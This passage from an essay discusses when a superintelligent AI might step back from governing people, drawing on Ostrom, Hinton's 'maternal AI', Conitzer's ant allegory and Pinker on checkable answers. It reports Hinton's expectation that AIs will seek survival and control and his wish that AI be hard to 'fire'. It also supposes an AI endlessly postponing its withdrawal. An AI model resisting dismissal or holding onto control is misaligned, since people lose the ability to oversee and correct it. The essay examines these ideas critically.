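3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Punishments start small and get heavier for repeated offences.
6. People can settle disputes cheaply and quickly.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
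8. In large systems, smaller groups run their own affairs within bigger ones.

The author would have the AI step back once enough communities met these conditions for society to stay stable without central coordination. Unlike testing individuals, this doesn't require everyone to be competent, and it relies on things people can observe, such as whether a community settles its own disputes. This test would also have caught the problem with the worm drugs, since a community that meets the conditions has some way to get its members to contribute.

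The author doesn't say who would carry out the test, though. If the AI did, it could keep postponing its withdrawal by finding small faults in a community's monitoring. Ostrom's seventh condition is a secure right to organise, and a community that a superintelligence can overrule at any moment doesn't have one, so it can't fully meet the conditions until the AI has given up that power. The AI would therefore have to withdraw at least partly before anyone could know whether the community was ready. It might withdraw from one activity at a time, for example by letting a town run its own water supply for two years before stepping back from the hospitals.

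Ostrom also identified conditions that lasting institutions share. They are a reasonable checklist, but a community that meets them may still not last. A village pasture is much simpler to govern than a power grid or an army.

### Whether Hinton's child grows up

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares a safe superintelligence to a mother. At a conference in August 2025, he warned that intelligent AI systems would try to stay alive and gain more control, and he didn't think people could prevent this by dominating them (Fortune, 2025). He suggested that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct, because a mother and baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one.

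A baby controls its mother by crying. In Magdaleno (2026), *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre?*, a report from a science festival in Tenerife, Hinton says that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up. An AI that could rewrite its own code should likewise not want to remove its concern for people.

Babies grow up, but Hinton hardly discusses whether people would outgrow a maternal AI. He comes closest on a slide, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, that says such an AI would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". An AI with that wish would have a reason to teach people whatever they could learn. But the word "limited" suggests they would never catch up with it, and Hinton also expects maternal AIs to protect people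 from rogue ones, which they might have to do indefinitely.

Hinton's image of AI as a mother also rules out ending help on request. Boran (2026) quotes his explanation that "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother". She argues that we need governance and accountability from AI instead of a dated view of motherhood. Hinton wants the AI to be hard to dismiss because he doubts that people could control a superintelligence by giving it orders. If he is right, an AI that cares about people is much safer than one that only has to obey them. But although a baby can get its mother's attention by crying, it can't decide what she does next, including whether she leaves it alone.

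An AI could keep caring about people without continuing to run their lives. A mother usually still cares about her 40-year-old daughter, but she no longer cuts up her daughter's food. Hinton's proposal would be more attractive if the AI's maternal instinct also included stepping back in this way.

Yudkowsky notes that a six-month-old baby doesn't want to become an adult, and that an AI following only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something else entirely. Hinton's image leaves out this difficulty. The people around a baby want it to grow up, but if an AI became everyone's mother, there would be no other adults to want this. People would have to want it for themselves, or the AI would have to want it for them.

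### Tasks that no person can learn

People may never be able to do some tasks, however well an AI teaches them. In Infobae's *Geoffrey Hinton advierte sobre el futuro* (2026), Hinton says AI may understand things people never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this possibility through seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI and the ants stand for us. In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and kill anteaters for their colonies, but they never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the ants begin to die in large numbers.

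Later memoirs give the humans more knowledge and different powers:

- In the fourth, they may only give the ants information. They manage to tell them where to find food, but they can't explain infectious disease.
- In the fifth, they may do only things that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.
- In the sixth, they may do almost anything except change the ants' way of life. They fill Mars with laboratories to keep the ants safe on Earth.
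- In the seventh, a council guesses what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It has decided that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so the humans build spaceships.

Conitzer asks how anyone could give a superintelligence sensible instructions, not when it should leave, but his story is a hard case for all four rules. If the humans left on a fixed date, the fungus could kill ants that an antifungal would have saved. The ants would never pass a test on infectious disease. They could ask the humans to go, but they wouldn't understand what they would lose. If the decision were left to the humans, the humans would have to rely on something like the council, which Conitzer thinks might end up following its own view of what is good for ants.

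Conitzer considers the possibility that people will never be in the ants' position, because AI will get only a little further than an expert could with a lifetime of study, or than several generations could by working together. People could then still make useful decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that we can be confident of this, and points out that after a century physicists still struggle to understand quantum mechanics intuitively.

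If some gaps can't be closed, people could aim for a more modest kind of independence, in which they can survive, govern themselves and competently oversee any AI they use. Ants have survived for more than a hundred million years without understanding disease. People who could grow food, run a basic health service and settle their own disputes could manage without an AI, even if they lost treatments that only the AI could provide. But a patient who needed one of those treatments might die, so a community could be independent in this sense while some of its members still depended on the AI.

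The standard may also rise over time. People manage without a cure for a disease when none exists, but once an AI supplies one, few will consider life without it acceptable. They will then depend on the AI even though they have lost no skill. A community that wants to stay able to live without AI would have to decide in advance which losses it could bear, and keep to that decision as life with the AI improved.

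Oversight is the most doubtful part of this modest aim. People can sometimes check an answer that they couldn't have found. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is correct. Doctors can test whether a drug works without knowing why it does. Infobae reports that Steven Pinker, a psychologist who debated Hinton in Tenerife, argued that AI will be useful only if its answers are correct and can be checked. Hinton thought that if a far superior AI tells you something is true, you had better believe it.

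Pinker's condition is the better one for deciding what to delegate. Being right about a thousand claims that people could check is weaker evidence that an AI is right about claims they can't check, especially if it can tell which are which. People could refuse to let it act on claims they can't check when a mistake couldn't be reversed. They would lose some benefits, perhaps large ones, as the ants do when the humans may not use the antifungal.

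An AI could also leave behind tools that people can use without fully understanding them. It could teach people to make and store a drug they would never have discovered, whereas the humans couldn't teach an ant to use a spray. Yudkowsky suggests something similar for society as a whole. He imagines an AI that sets a few background rules, simple enough for people to learn in a reasonable time, so that they can understand, predict and change their world. He leaves this out of his initial design because it is only his guess about what people would want.

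A tool frees people from depending on the AI only if they can also repair and replace it. If the fungus evolves resistance to the drug, they may need the AI again. Tools therefore work best for problems that stay much the same, such as purifying water, and less well for a disease or an enemy that adapts.

People might instead change themselves until they could understand what the AI understands. Conitzer excludes this from his story with his "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption. Goertzel is much keener on the idea. He would like some copies of himself to merge with powerful AI minds and others to stay much as he is now, and he would like everyone else to have the same choice. He also reports an objection from Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, who thinks that machines will improve so quickly that the human part of a combined mind will soon be irrelevant.

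Whether enhancement makes people independent depends on which abilities they keep when the AI is gone. A drug or genetic change that permanently improved someone's memory would raise her unaided performance. An implant that sent hard questions to a company's computers would only make the AI's help harder to notice. Some people would refuse enhancement and might then depend on enhanced people instead of on an AI. The enhanced people would have their own reasons to say that the others weren't ready to be independent.
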